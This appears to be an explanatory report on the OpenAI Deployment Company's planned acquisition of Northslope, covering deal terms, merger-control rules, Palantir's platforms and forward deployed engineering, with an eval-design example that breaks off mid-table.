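# OpenAI's acquisition of Northslope

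## What did OpenAI agree to buy, and has the purchase gone through?

On 8 July 2026 the OpenAI Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, a firm that builds artificial-intelligence software for large organisations. The purchase had not closed when it was announced. OpenAI gave the news first to Axios, which published *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). The Deployment Company posted its own notice, "The OpenAI Deployment Company to acquire Northslope", the same day. This was its second purchase, after the consultancy Tomoro in May.

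OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. It trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and sells access to them to the public and to businesses. The Deployment Company, which the press often shortens to DeployCo, sends engineers to build AI systems for particular customers. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 11 May as a standalone business unit with outside investors. OpenAI has majority ownership and control.

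The engineers are called forward deployed engineers (FDEs). They are software engineers who work inside a customer's organisation and build systems around the work people do there. The goal is a production system, which is software that staff rely on in their daily work, rather than a trial or demonstration. Much of this business used to go to consultancies and to systems integrators, which connect software from several suppliers to a customer's existing systems.

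A business that OpenAI controls has agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, an American software company. Palantir's platforms combine an organisation's scattered data and run applications on top of it. Palantir's customers include companies, armies and intelligence agencies, and it was placing engineers with its customers long before OpenAI did. In a December 2025 press release, Northslope called itself a "Palantir-native applied AI company", meaning that its business is built on Palantir's platforms.

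### What the companies disclosed

Axios reported that the parties did not disclose the terms. The price and form of payment are unknown. Payment could be in cash, shares in the Deployment Company or in OpenAI itself, or instalments that depend on later results. The parties also gave no headcount for Northslope and no target date for closing. OpenAI disclosed more about Tomoro in May, when it put the incoming staff at approximately 150 and said it expected to close "in the coming months".

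There is also no public information on how the Deployment Company plans to keep Northslope's engineers. This is a serious gap, because most of what it is paying for is people who know how to do a certain job, and they can resign. Buyers usually make part of the money conditional on staff staying for some years, but it is not known whether the Deployment Company did so, or for how many of the staff.

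Two mistakes have travelled with the news, and both make the deal look bigger or further along than the evidence allows.

One discrepancy is over the number of engineers. Axios wrote that the purchase expands the Deployment Company's bench *to* hundreds of FDEs. TNW's *OpenAI buys Northslope to put its engineers inside your business* turned this into a claim that Northslope itself adds hundreds. Tomoro was to bring about 150 people, including "Deployment Specialists" as well as FDEs, and the Deployment Company has presumably hired others since May. If "hundreds" means at least 200, Axios's wording is consistent with Northslope bringing either fifty engineers or two hundred.

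The other mistake is about timing. SignalBase's *OpenAI Acquires Northslope Technologies, Expanding AI* (2026) says that OpenAI "has acquired" the firm and dates the acquisition to 8 July, which is the date of the announcement. TNW's headline also presents the purchase as complete, though its article reports that the deal still needed regulatory clearance. Naming OpenAI as the buyer is a more forgivable shorthand, since OpenAI controls the company that signed, but it leaves out that other investors own part of that company.

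### What "customary regulatory approvals" involves

Axios reported that the deal is subject to "customary regulatory approvals". No one has said publicly which approvals are needed or from which countries, though the United States is the obvious candidate.

The basic American merger rule, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition (Chambers, *Merger Control 2026*, 2026). It applies to deals of any size. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR) also requires the parties to larger deals to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before closing.

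Whether the parties must file depends first on the value of the deal. The FTC adjusts the threshold every year in a notice titled *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act*. The threshold rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, according to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*. The threshold in force on the day a deal closes is the one that applies, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*, so the 2026 figure applies to this purchase unless it closes after the next yearly revision takes effect.

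Above that line there is a middle band in which the size of the two parties matters as well:

| Value of the deal | Must the parties file in the US? |
| --- | --- |
| $133.9 million or less | No |
| Above $133.9 million, up to $535.5 million | Only if both parties are large enough |
| Above $535.5 million | Yes, whatever the size of the parties |

(Some deals are exempt even when they meet these tests.)

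The law measures each party's size at its ultimate parent. The buyer's parent is almost certainly OpenAI, which is easily large enough, but it is less clear whether Northslope is. Roughly speaking, a company outside manufacturing that is acquired by a big buyer meets the 2026 test if it has at least $26.8 million in total assets or $267.8 million in annual sales. A firm of engineers can be worth a great deal while owning little beyond cash, laptops and unpaid invoices, so it could quite possibly sell for $300 million without a filing being due.

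If a filing is due, each side submits a notification and the buyer pays a fee, which Lowenstein Sandler puts at $35,000 for deals under $189.6 million, rising in steps to $2.46 million for the largest. The standard waiting period is 30 days, according to the FTC's *Early Termination Notices*, and the parties may ask for it to end sooner if the agencies see no competitive problem. If neither agency has acted when the period ends, the parties can close the deal. The US agencies don't formally approve it, and they can still sue later.

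An agency that has doubts about a deal can issue a second request (FTC, 2026), which is a demand for further information and documents. The parties then cannot close until they have handed over the material, which commonly takes months, and usually waited a further 30 days. The agency can then let the deal through, negotiate conditions or go to court to block it.

On 12 February 2026, a federal court in Texas ruled against a longer notification form that the FTC had introduced, and an appeal followed. The ruling affects how much the parties must submit with a filing, but not the filing thresholds or the 30-day waiting period.

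A second request for Northslope would be a surprise. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) described the first half of the year as more permissive for US technology mergers, with the agencies clearing or declining to challenge a series of large deals. The Northslope purchase looks small beside them. Even after it, the Deployment Company would have hundreds of FDEs, while the biggest consultancies in the same line of work employ hundreds of thousands of people. A regulator would more naturally worry that a model maker is buying a firm that might otherwise have recommended a competitor's models. That is a real concern for customers, but it would be a weak merger case while so many other firms offer the same service.

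### Britain

Northslope has an office in London, which SignalBase lists as one of the company's three hubs, along with New York and Denver. Two British legal regimes may therefore be relevant to the purchase.

The first is ordinary merger control, which the Competition and Markets Authority runs. Notification is voluntary, but the authority can open an investigation on its own initiative if a deal meets one of several tests. The simplest requires £100 million of British turnover, which Northslope is unlikely to have. A newer test, in force since January 2025, fits better. It applies when one party has at least a third of some British market and more than £350 million of British turnover, and the other has a British connection. Parliament wrote it with large firms buying small ones in mind. A London office is probably enough of a connection, so the outcome would depend on whether OpenAI's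 British business is big enough and how the authority defined the market.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers 17 sensitive sectors, including artificial intelligence. Where it applies, the buyer must notify the government and wait for clearance before completing the deal. American buyers are not exempt. The initial review takes up to 30 working days. The government has defined fairly specific activities within each sector, so using AI does not by itself bring a company under the Act. Whether the Act applies to this deal would depend on what Northslope's London staff do, which the companies haven't disclosed.

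### Does the phrase reveal anything about the price?

The deal needs approvals, but no one has confirmed an American filing. The $133.9 million threshold for such filings therefore does not establish that the Deployment Company is paying more than that.

The wording is weak evidence. OpenAI used almost the same wording when it announced the Tomoro purchase in May: "customary closing conditions, including applicable regulatory approvals". Lawyers routinely put such language into agreements, and "applicable" allows for the possibility that no approvals apply. The British national-security regime also has no minimum price, so a $20 million deal could need approval there but no filing in the United States.

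The lack of an American filing would not show that the price was low, either. The price could still be as high as $535.5 million if Northslope's accounts showed that the company was small enough. The only other relevant public number is the Deployment Company's initial investment of more than $4 billion. That money also has to pay for Tomoro, any later purchases and running the business, so the total is too high to be much use as a ceiling. Any figure for the price that does not come from someone with access to the contract is a guess.

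### Status in December 2026

The last confirmed status is from 8 July 2026, when the companies had agreed to the deal and were waiting for approvals. No closing notice from either company had been found by early December.

The usual length of regulatory reviews gives some reason to think the deal has closed anyway. If the parties filed in the United States within two weeks of the announcement, the 30-day waiting period would have ended by about 21 August. A British national-security review begun at the same time would normally have reached its first decision in early September. With no second request in the United States and no in-depth inquiry in London, a purchase this size would ordinarily be complete by the autumn. But outsiders would not see a delay caused by the parties themselves, for example over staff contracts or a customer's consent.

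The lack of a closing notice is only weak evidence that the purchase hasn't closed. Private companies have no general duty to announce that a purchase has closed, and many never follow up their first announcement. American merger filings are confidential, but the FTC publishes a list of deals for which it has ended the waiting period early, naming the buyer and the target. An entry there would prove that the parties had filed and that the agencies had let them proceed, but not that the deal had closed. A deal that waited out its full 30 days would not appear on the list.

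## What does Northslope build, and what happens to its tie with Palantir?

Former Palantir employees founded Northslope in 2024 to build applications on Palantir's software for the organisations that use it. Bill Ward, the founder and chief executive, had been a forward deployed engineer at Palantir. In October 2025, *Northslope*, a company profile on the recruitment site Built In LA, reported 100 employees, more than 90% of them Palantir alumni.

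That headcount helps resolve the discrepancy over "hundreds" of engineers. Tomoro's 150 people and Northslope's 100 come to about 250, which fits Axios's description of the combined team. TNW reported that Northslope alone would bring hundreds, which would mean the firm had doubled in nine months. That is possible, since it was growing quickly, but Axios's account doesn't depend on that growth.

In December 2025 Palantir made Northslope the first member of "Vanguard: Elite", a network for its partners. Northslope's announcement gave no criteria for joining, so the title is better evidence of Palantir's goodwill than of any measured standard. Ted Mabrey, Palantir's global head of commercial business, said Palantir was "extremely bullish" on Northslope. Such a title probably helps a small partner mostly through introductions to new customers.

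Northslope's funding also came from people with ties to Palantir. In January 2026 Northslope announced that it had raised $22 million in a Series A, typically a start-up's first large round of venture capital. Its lead investors were Friends & Family Capital, founded by Palantir's former chief financial officer, Colin Anderson, and Goldcrest Capital, founded by Adam Ross, Palantir's first independent board member. A group of Palantir alumni also invested, including a co-founder whom the announcement did not name. The announcement did not list Palantir itself as an investor, so Palantir has no disclosed stake in Northslope and no disclosed way to block a sale.

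Northslope said in January that its revenue had grown "nearly 7x" over the previous year. It didn't give the starting figure, which would have been very small for a firm founded in 2024. Salaries can be used to estimate its revenue roughly. Fast AI Jobs (2026) gives a median of about $181,000 for forward deployed engineers, based on 211 salaries from many employers. At that rate, 100 people cost $18 million a year. The same site lists Northslope's total funding as $22 million, all from a round announced after 2025 ended, so customers presumably covered most of that year's payroll. With a smaller staff in the early months, Northslope plausibly had 2025 revenue of $10 million or more, up from perhaps $1.5 million, though this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

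In June 2026 the firm opened a fourth office, in Abu Dhabi, where six of its engineers had been working since March.

### Foundry, AIP and the ontology

Northslope has built on three Palantir platforms. Foundry brings an organisation's data together, AIP connects language models to that data, and Gotham serves defence and intelligence users.

Large organisations need something like Foundry because their data is usually scattered across different systems. A manufacturer may keep its purchase orders in one system, its stock records in another and its production schedule in a spreadsheet. According to Mint's *Palantir expands sovereign AI push with NVIDIA*, the defence contractor L3Harris had more than 30 resource-planning systems, and joining them took more than 5,000 scheduled data feeds.

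Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* (2026) describes how the platform combines data from different sources. Programs called connectors copy data from each source into tables in Foundry. Other programs, called transforms, clean and combine those tables. Foundry records which tables each table was made from, so an engineer can trace a wrong number back to its source.

The ontology, built on top of the tables, is a shared model of the organisation's objects, the links between them and the actions that people or software may take on them. Each row of a table becomes an object, such as a particular aircraft or order, and each column becomes a property, such as a delivery date. An action is a defined set of changes and can include conditions that Foundry checks before making the changes.

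This is especially useful for language models. A model working from raw tables has to guess that "MAT_NO" in one table and "part_id" in another mean the same thing, and the tables don't show which changes are allowed. With an ontology, engineers define both in advance. Many databases already have a semantic layer, which gives columns plain business names. Palantir says the ontology also holds the business logic, the permitted actions and the security rules.

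Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst at the research firm Infotech, noted in Observer's *Can Palantir CEO Alex Karp Turn Shorter Contracts Into Long-Term Growth?* (2026) that the idea of ontologies is older than Palantir, and credited the company with being early to connect them to real decisions. So a firm that leaves Palantir can keep building ontologies, though it would need other software to run them.

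### An illustrative example: a late valve in a rocket factory

This example is invented and simpler than a real factory. A company is building two rocket engines. Engine A needs a valve by 10 March, and the supplier has promised it for 3 March. The supplier then emails that the valve will arrive on 24 March, 14 days after Engine A needs it. Engine A's schedule has five spare days before its test, so the test will slip by nine days. The storeroom already holds an identical valve for Engine B, which doesn't need it until 13 April.

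An engineer from a firm like Northslope would have set up an ontology along these lines:

| Part of the ontology | In this factory |
| --- | --- |
| Objects | Purchase orders, valves, engines, tests |
| Links | Each order to its valve, each valve to its engine, each engine to its test |
| Actions | Reassign a valve; move a test date |
| Conditions on reassigning a valve | Both engines use the same valve design; the person approving has authority over both engines |

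The application then works as follows.

1. The supplier's email arrives in Foundry, which already holds copies of the purchase orders, stock records and build schedule.
2. A small program sends the email to a language model, together with the open orders from that supplier. The model returns the order number and the new delivery date.
3. Ordinary code follows the links from the order to the valve, to Engine A and to its test, and calculates the nine-day slip. It also searches for identical valves and finds the one for Engine B.
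4. The language model drafts a proposal: use Engine B's valve in Engine A now, and put the late valve in Engine B, where it will arrive 20 days before anyone needs it.
5. A production planner sees the proposal on a screen, next to the original email, and approves it.
6. Foundry checks the conditions, changes the links in the ontology and sends the change to the factory's own planning system. Palantir calls this last step writeback.

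The language model does only two of these jobs, reading the email and drafting the proposal. A cheap model could probably do both, which matters when Palantir argues with OpenAI about how much the model is worth.

The conditions in step 6 would not catch every mistake. Suppose the email said 24 May and the model read 24 March. The swap would leave Engine B without a valve, but Foundry would allow it because the conditions cover only the valve design and the planner's authority. The planner would have to notice the wrong date. A customer can also leave the planner out, because AIP allows a program that calls a language model to edit the ontology directly. As part of the design, engineers like Northslope's decide with the customer which changes a person must approve.

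In this example, Palantir supplies most of the software and another company supplies the model. Northslope would write a small share of the code but do much of the design work, because it would work out everything specific to the factory: which objects matter, how to calculate the slip, what the planner sees and who may approve a swap.

### A software company or a services firm?

Northslope called itself a software company in its December and January announcements. In January it pitched "connected AI application suites" that would fit each customer like custom software and cost about as much to run as a standard product. To do that, different customers' suites would have to share much of their code. For example, a second rocket factory could start from the first one's valve application and change perhaps a fifth of it.

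Other descriptions make Northslope sound more like a services firm. Simplify's *Northslope Technologies*, a profile on a jobs site, lists setting up Palantir for new customers, building more applications for existing ones, running the platform on a customer's behalf and lending engineers to a customer's team. In its June announcement, Northslope said it builds "unique codebases" around each organisation. It also said its contracts pay for a usable product rather than hours worked, which is unusual for a services firm and puts more of the risk on Northslope if a project overruns.

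Northslope is most likely a services firm with some reusable parts. Outsiders can't tell how large those parts are. If they are small, the Deployment Company is buying little besides the engineers' time and skill.

### Customers and results

Northslope says its products help doctors catch cancer earlier, aerospace manufacturers build better rockets and energy producers supply more renewable power. It named no customers and gave no figures for these claims in the January announcement. The cancer claim would need the most support, because showing that an application leads to earlier diagnosis requires comparing patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors didn't.

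One named customer is Shift4, an American payments company. Palantir's *AIPCon*, a forum page for a Palantir customer event, lists "Northslope + Shift4" among the demonstrations but doesn't give the demonstration's date or describe what the application did.

There are innocent reasons for the silence. Northslope lists national security among its fields, and many companies forbid suppliers to discuss their work. Palantir's own customers have said more. Mint reported that McCarthy Building Companies, a construction firm, estimates that an application for drafting subcontractor agreements will save 30,000 hours a year. Tampa General Hospital uses Palantir's software to manage patient flow, staff nurses and spot early signs of sepsis. These examples illustrate what people build on these platforms, but there is no sign that Northslope built either one.

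The public evidence that Northslope does good work is indirect: its revenue grew, Palantir praised it, and OpenAI's subsidiary wants to buy it. The planned purchase is probably the best evidence, since a serious buyer would normally ask to speak to customers before signing. Palantir's praise is weaker evidence, because every application Northslope sold also brought business to Palantir.

### Northslope was widening before the sale

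The deal looks odd from the winter announcements alone. In December Ward said that "ontology-first AI" on Palantir's software was the only option for companies that wanted to lead their industries. In January Ross predicted that "the next Palantir will be built on Palantir". Less than six months later, Northslope agreed to sell itself to a business controlled by OpenAI.

The tie with Palantir had begun to change in the spring. On 23 April Northslope announced a practice devoted to Gemini Enterprise, Google's system for building and running AI agents in companies. Its standard description of itself, which in January had named Palantir in the first sentence, no longer mentioned Palantir. In an announcement on 18 June, three weeks before the OpenAI deal, Northslope said that it "builds across the leading AI platforms and model labs". It named Palantir as the founders' former employer and claimed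 to have helped define the forward deployed engineer model beyond Palantir, but did not mention building on Palantir's software.

The work probably changed more slowly than the description. A recruitment advert from May 2026, Jack and Jill's *Forward Deployed Software Engineer at Northslope Technologies*, still described the job as building on Foundry and AIP. A practice that was eleven weeks old when the deal was signed can't have brought in much revenue. Most of Northslope's income in July probably still came from applications built on Palantir's software, although the firm has never published a breakdown.

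Northslope may have made the spring change to look attractive to buyers other than Palantir, or because customers had asked for it. A company that already pays for Google's cloud may not want to license Foundry as well. The dates fit either explanation, and both could be true.

The Google practice may be harder to keep than the Palantir one. Palantir offers OpenAI's models alongside others, while Google offers Gemini Enterprise to get companies using Google's AI. A business that OpenAI controls would be sending engineers to sell a direct competitor's product. Neither OpenAI nor Google has said what will happen to the practice.

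### The relationship after closing

Very little is public about what Northslope and Palantir will do together once the deal closes. According to an unconfirmed secondhand account, the Deployment Company's notice allows "select joint commercial engagements" with Palantir. If that wording is accurate, "select" suggests that the companies will decide customer by customer, a much narrower arrangement than the partnership they announced in December. It would not settle whether Northslope keeps its Vanguard: Elite status or who looks after the applications already running. No comment from Palantir on the purchase had been found by early December.

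At first, Northslope carried on under its own name, as one would expect of a firm whose sale had not closed. Fast AI Jobs has an advert for a New York engineer dated 13 July, five days after the announcement, and the site counted 11 open positions at Northslope.

### Why the two can work together

OpenAI and Palantir can both earn money from the same application. In the valve example, OpenAI could charge for the two calls to its model, and Palantir for the platform everything runs on. Foundry gives customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and lets them connect their own.

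The Northslope deal did not end that arrangement. Palantir still listed OpenAI among AIP's model suppliers in August. In September it still documented a way to send requests through Foundry in OpenAI's format, so that software written for OpenAI's service would work there too. Over the summer, a customer posting as PellaML asked on Palantir's forum when AIP would offer OpenAI's newest models, in a thread titled *When will GPT-5.6 Sol/Terra/Luna, Grok 4.5, and Claude Fable 5 be available*, and the answer was "very soon". Dropping OpenAI would almost certainly annoy customers who had chosen its models.

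Customers give both companies a further reason to cooperate. A manufacturer that relies on an application every day will want the people who built it to maintain it, whoever owns their firm. The customer ordinarily has its own contract with Palantir, so Palantir would come into conflict with its own customer if it tried to shut Northslope's engineers out of a live production system.

### Why they may clash

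Palantir and the Deployment Company both want to be the firm that connects AI models to the rest of a customer's business. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook* describes the Deployment Company's engineers as building systems that tie OpenAI's models to a customer's data, tools and control mechanisms. Palantir's Foundry and AIP do the same for any model. A customer that had a good connecting layer from OpenAI would have less reason to pay for Palantir's.

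Palantir already has many large organisations' data in order, which Laura Bratton wrote in The Information arguably puts it in a better position than OpenAI or Anthropic to deliver AI agents to businesses. Palantir also has its own engineers to send to customers. On its August earnings call, chief technology officer Shyam Sankar credited AIP and those engineering teams for the company's growth, Channel Dive reported. Northslope's staff were useful to Palantir as additional help. Under OpenAI's control, they work for a competitor and know in detail how Palantir's software works and where customers find it frustrating.

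The companies also disagree about how much the model matters. OpenAI wants customers to see its models as hard to replace, while Palantir wants models to be interchangeable because the lasting value would then lie in the layer it sells. StatementDog's *Palantir Technologies Inc. (PLTR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of the August call, summarises Palantir's position as letting customers switch models so that they aren't tied to a single supplier. In the valve factory, a customer on AIP could move the email-reading step to a cheaper model. A Deployment Company engineer would have a reason not to suggest that switch unless the cheaper model was also OpenAI's.

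On 2 July, six days before the Northslope announcement, *‘Something has gone completely wrong’* (Moore, 2026) reported an interview in which Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, attacked OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, Palantir's management told investors that AIP and the company's engineers had beaten a frontier AI lab's own team in a head-to-head contest, according to Futurum Group's *Palantir Q2 FY 2026 Earnings Surge on US Commercial AI Demand*. This is Palantir's own account of a contest it won, so it is weak evidence of how such contests usually go. But it does show that Palantir's engineers and at least one lab's engineers were already competing for the same work.

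By the autumn Palantir had built its sales pitch around "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a customer runs and adapts under its own control. In October it announced a partnership with Armada, a maker of modular data centres, to let customers run open-weight models on their own hardware. Developers of such models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. Karp wrote in the November shareholder letter, which Observer quoted, that Palantir had "no interest in building software that leeches the value and alpha from our partners". "Alpha" is investors' slang for an edge over competitors.

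The best concrete support for the pitch came from L3Harris. It adapted open models to its own data, and in less than 48 hours had one that outperformed the frontier model it had been using, at 95% lower cost. Ryan Taylor, Palantir's chief revenue officer, reported these preliminary results on the November call, according to 6ix's transcript, *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He did not name the frontier model or describe the task. Small models trained for one narrow task often beat large general ones at it, so the result is plausible, but it is weak evidence about harder or more varied work.

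These statements may not be a reaction to the Northslope deal. Karp's interview came before the announcement, and Palantir would have good commercial reasons to sell sovereign AI regardless of Northslope. But the statements show that Northslope is moving between two companies whose leaders publicly disagree about where the value in business AI lies. Joint projects are still possible, but Palantir has little reason to send Northslope new customers. It can send them to other partners, such as Deloitte, which has an alliance with Palantir and builds on both Foundry and AIP.

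What the engineers learn about customers is another problem. According to Palantir's forum, the companies whose models run in AIP keep none of the customer's data. That protects the text that passes through a model, but not what an engineer learns about how a factory works after six months there. Palantir had little reason to worry about this while Northslope was independent. With the Deployment Company as their employer, Palantir and some of its customers may want written limits on what the engineers can share with their new colleagues. National-security customers seem the most likely to insist.

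### What would survive a break

Northslope is more likely to drift away from Palantir slowly than to break with it suddenly. Existing applications would keep running while new work went elsewhere. Still, imagining that Northslope could never work with Palantir's software again helps in judging what the Deployment Company is buying.

The engineers would keep most of their value. They know how to find the decision that is costing a factory money, work out which data bears on it and get planners to use the result, and those skills don't depend on Foundry. TNW wrote that OpenAI was buying "the method as much as the people". The method is the most valuable part, though it is hard to separate from the people. The engineers would lose their fluency in Palantir's tools, which is worth a lot to a Palantir customer but little to anyone else.

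Some of the code would be easier to move than the rest. Foundry mainly stores tables in Apache Iceberg, an open format that other data platforms can read, and engineers write many of the cleaning programs in common languages such as Python and SQL. Those could move with some rewriting. An application with a custom-built screen could keep it, but engineers would have to replace every call the application makes to the ontology. They would probably have to rebuild from scratch anything made with Palantir's point-and-click tools, along with the underlying software that checks permissions and writes changes back to the customer's systems. Northslope says that AI agents help it maintain its code, and if they do that well, the rebuilding would cost less than it once did.

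Northslope's customers are the part of the business least certain to stay after the acquisition. Many of them presumably hired Northslope because they had already bought Palantir's software and wanted more out of it. If they had to choose between the two companies, most would keep Palantir, because replacing its platform would disrupt far more than the applications Northslope built. The Deployment Company could then end up with nearly all of Northslope's skill but only a minority of its current revenue. That might be acceptable to a buyer that has more than $4 billion and can sell to its own investors' companies, but it would be a poor bargain if the price assumed that the Palantir work would continue.

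## What do forward deployed engineers do inside a customer's business?

Most of Northslope's engineers learned their way of working at Palantir, which developed the approach because its customers could not use its software alone. The customers were experts in running factories or hospitals, but few could have combined their scattered data themselves. The software also wasn't ready for customers to use on their own. An engineer who joined Palantir in 2015 and stayed eight years wrote in *Reflections on Palantir* that giving customers direct access to the tools seemed a radical step at the time.

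Palantir sent engineers along with the software. Meline von Brentano, a Palantir executive quoted in Fortune (2026), described taking software engineers out of the Palo Alto office to serve "incredibly skilled but non-technical operators". The job title dates from 2011, according to *Forward-deployed Job Titles* (Hollands, 2026). Palantir gave it to its solutions and integration engineers, whose jobs usually rank low at software companies, and nicknamed them "Deltas" after the US Army's Delta Force.

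A forward deployed engineer watches people do their jobs, writes software for that work within days or weeks, and rewrites it if they don't like it. A sales engineer, by contrast, demonstrates a product and answers technical questions, mostly before the customer signs. A management consultant typically studies an organisation and recommends changes that other people carry out. Systems integrators also build systems, but traditionally from requirements that the customer agrees in advance, on a schedule that can run for years.

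The former Palantir engineer's first big customer was Airbus. He spent a year working in its Toulouse factory four days a week. Airbus's chief executive had told Palantir that the biggest problem was speeding up production of the A350 airliner. The team put work orders, missing parts and quality problems on one screen, where staff could tick off tasks, see what other teams were doing and look up how colleagues had fixed similar defects. He credits the software with helping Airbus quadruple the pace of production. Airbus was already working to raise production, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the software.

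Palantir's FDEs wrote code quickly for one customer at a time and took shortcuts that would have caused trouble anywhere else. A second group, the product development engineers, rarely visited customers and built general versions of what the FDEs had made. For example, FDEs kept having to pull data out of SAP, a widely used business system, so the product engineers built an import tool called Magritte. They also built Contour for charts and Workshop for simple applications. Much of Foundry began as a collection of such tools. Without the product engineers, Palantir would probably have remained a services firm doing one-off projects.

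### OpenAI's in-house group

OpenAI had its own FDEs before it launched the Deployment Company. *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026) reports that the group grew from two people in 2025 to about 140 by August 2026. Colin Jarvis, who leads the group, said that OpenAI wants to keep it relatively small and use it mainly to learn what its products and models lack. OpenAI wants to keep expanding the Deployment Company to meet customer demand. New recruits to the in-house group can expect to spend about half their time with customers, or closer to 80% in Japan and the United Arab Emirates.

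The group's best-documented example of customer work becoming a product began at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. According to ZenML's summary of an interview with Jarvis, Klarna had more than 400 customer-service policies in 2023 and could not keep writing instructions for each one by hand. Jarvis helped the company build reusable instructions with blanks to fill in, and a set of tests for each type of request. OpenAI turned the method into a framework called Swarm and published the code. Its engineers then extended Swarm for T-Mobile, where the problem was about ten times as complex. The product team used the same ideas in a toolkit offered to all developers.

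Jarvis's rule of thumb is that perhaps 20% of the work for a first customer is reusable, rising to 50% after two or three more customers. These figures are closer to a target than a measurement. OpenAI's job advert *Platform Engineering Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* describes a small team that decides with the product engineers which work to generalize and which to keep specific to one customer.

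### From the first interviews to daily use

OpenAI says a typical Deployment Company engagement will start with a diagnostic of where AI could create the most value. The engineers and the customer will then pick a small number of workflows, and the engineers will design, build, test and deploy systems for them. OpenAI published this plan in May. At the end of July, the Deployment Company was still choosing its first customers, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*. The in-house group, which is lending the new company some engineers, is therefore the best guide to how the work goes in practice.

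During the diagnostic, engineers interview managers and sit with staff to find slow decisions, repetitive work and information that is hard to access. They then list possible projects, ranked by value and feasibility. Jarvis told Md Nur, in *Double-clicking on why forward deployed engineers will be key for agentic AI*, that his group found 23 possible uses at one semiconductor design company. The engineers largely control the list of projects, so its quality depends on whom they talk to. If they talk only to managers, they will learn the official procedure, which may leave out tools that staff actually use, such as a spreadsheet.

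The customer's leaders and operating teams then choose the workflows with the engineers. This should produce a defined scope and acceptance criteria, which are the results the system must achieve before the customer accepts it. In OpenAI's in-house group, a technical deployment lead agrees on both with the customer's sponsors and technical staff, according to OpenAI's job advert *Technical Deployment Lead, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)*. "Halve the time an analyst spends on a credit file, with no more errors than now" would be a much better criterion than "Help analysts work faster", which almost any system could meet. Jarvis says the criteria describe outcomes and not a particular design, so his engineers can change the design when users dislike it.

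Jarvis also warns against picking many minor projects at once. Each one tends to need its own data access, testing and approvals, so teams keep rebuilding the same foundations.

In the design stage, the engineers map the workflow and decide which steps to give to a model, which to ordinary code, and which to a person. They build an early prototype and work out what data the system needs. The customer's security, legal, and data teams decide whether the system can use that data. Some customers have formal review boards. OpenAI reports that at the bank BNY, one board reviews the use of data and another reconsiders AI projects before release.

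Getting access to data can take up a whole project. *Reflections on Palantir* describes customers who bought pilots of 8 to 12 weeks, in which the engineers spent nearly all the time getting the data and the last week scrambling for something to demonstrate. Departments often resisted because their importance rested on controlling access to that data. But some of the resistance came from real worries about security, which Palantir could ease by restricting access to individual rows and recording who had looked at what. AI agents make such controls more important, because an assistant that can read every personnel file might tell an employee what a colleague earns unless it is limited to the files that the employee may already open.

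Problems in the customer's data often show up during the building stage, such as one supplier listed under three names or outdated delivery dates. The engineers and the customer's technical staff make most of the decisions at this stage, and they produce working software connected to the customer's systems. The engineers don't always have to move the data. ZenML reports that for a carmaker in Asia, OpenAI's engineers built a layer that let a model query the manufacturing, logistics and procurement systems in place. The model used a simulator to compare ways of responding to a new tariff. Ordinary code enforced fixed rules, such as having at least two tyre suppliers.

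The customer's managers decide whether to release the system, and the engineers should leave behind software that staff use and somebody can maintain. The most common disappointment is probably that staff ignore the software. Jarvis told Md Nur that engineers who don't understand the users can end up with "a cool demo but no adoption", because people won't rely on results they can't check. The semiconductor company responded by moving engineers from a central AI team to the business areas that would use their work.

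Jarvis says good FDEs make themselves unnecessary, and if a customer needs them again for the same problem, they probably didn't fully solve it. His teams usually have one to five FDEs and stay for months or years, depending on the project. A team that stays for several years might be solving a series of new problems, or the customer might never have learned to manage without it.

### How a team tests the system

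A programmer can usually state exactly what ordinary software should return for a given input, but a language model's answers vary, and there are many acceptable ways to summarise a report. Teams therefore test the system on a sample of cases and count how often it does well enough. This is called an evaluation, or "eval".

OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design* works through an invented case in which a company wants to automate how it checks expense receipts. One model call reads a photo of the receipt. A second decides whether the receipt needs an audit, which it does if the purchase isn't travel-related, the total exceeds $50, the sums are wrong or someone has written an X on it.

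The engineers first need test cases with correct answers. The company has plenty of photos but no record of correct readings, so the engineers build a rough version of the system, run it, and ask the accountants to correct its output. This saves the accountants time, but a busy accountant may miss a plausible mistake, which is then recorded as a correct answer.

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) calls the finished collection a "golden set". It recommends dozens of examples, real where possible, including some rare ones where a mistake would be serious. It also recommends reading 50 to 100 early outputs and sorting the errors by type to see which types are common. The engineers should set some cases aside while they improve the system. Otherwise they may tune it to the test cases and report a higher accuracy than it will reach on new receipts.

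They then measure each step separately, as well as the final decision. In OpenAI's example, the model misread some prices on a Walmart receipt, so the items added up to $48.42 against a subtotal of $50.77. The second call wrongly reported that these figures added up. It still correctly chose an audit, because the receipt was for office supplies and came to more than $50. A test of the final decision alone would have counted this as a success, but the same weakness could let through a $30 petrol receipt with a real arithmetic error, which the accountants would want to catch.

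Code can check a total against the right answer, but an expert, or another model that grades as an expert would, has to judge summaries and explanations. Model graders are much cheaper than experts, but they also make mistakes, and OpenAI advises having experts audit them regularly.

The last decision is when the system may act without a person. This depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose that an accountant's check costs $2 and always catches the error, while a missed error costs $40. The system should then act alone only where it is wrong less than 5% of the time, because 5% of $40 is $2. Here are some invented results from a test on 500 receipts:

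| System's confidence | Receipts | Errors | Average cost of errors per receipt | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 300 | 6 (2%) | $0.80 | The system |
| Medium | 120 | 12 (10%) | $4.00 | An accountant |
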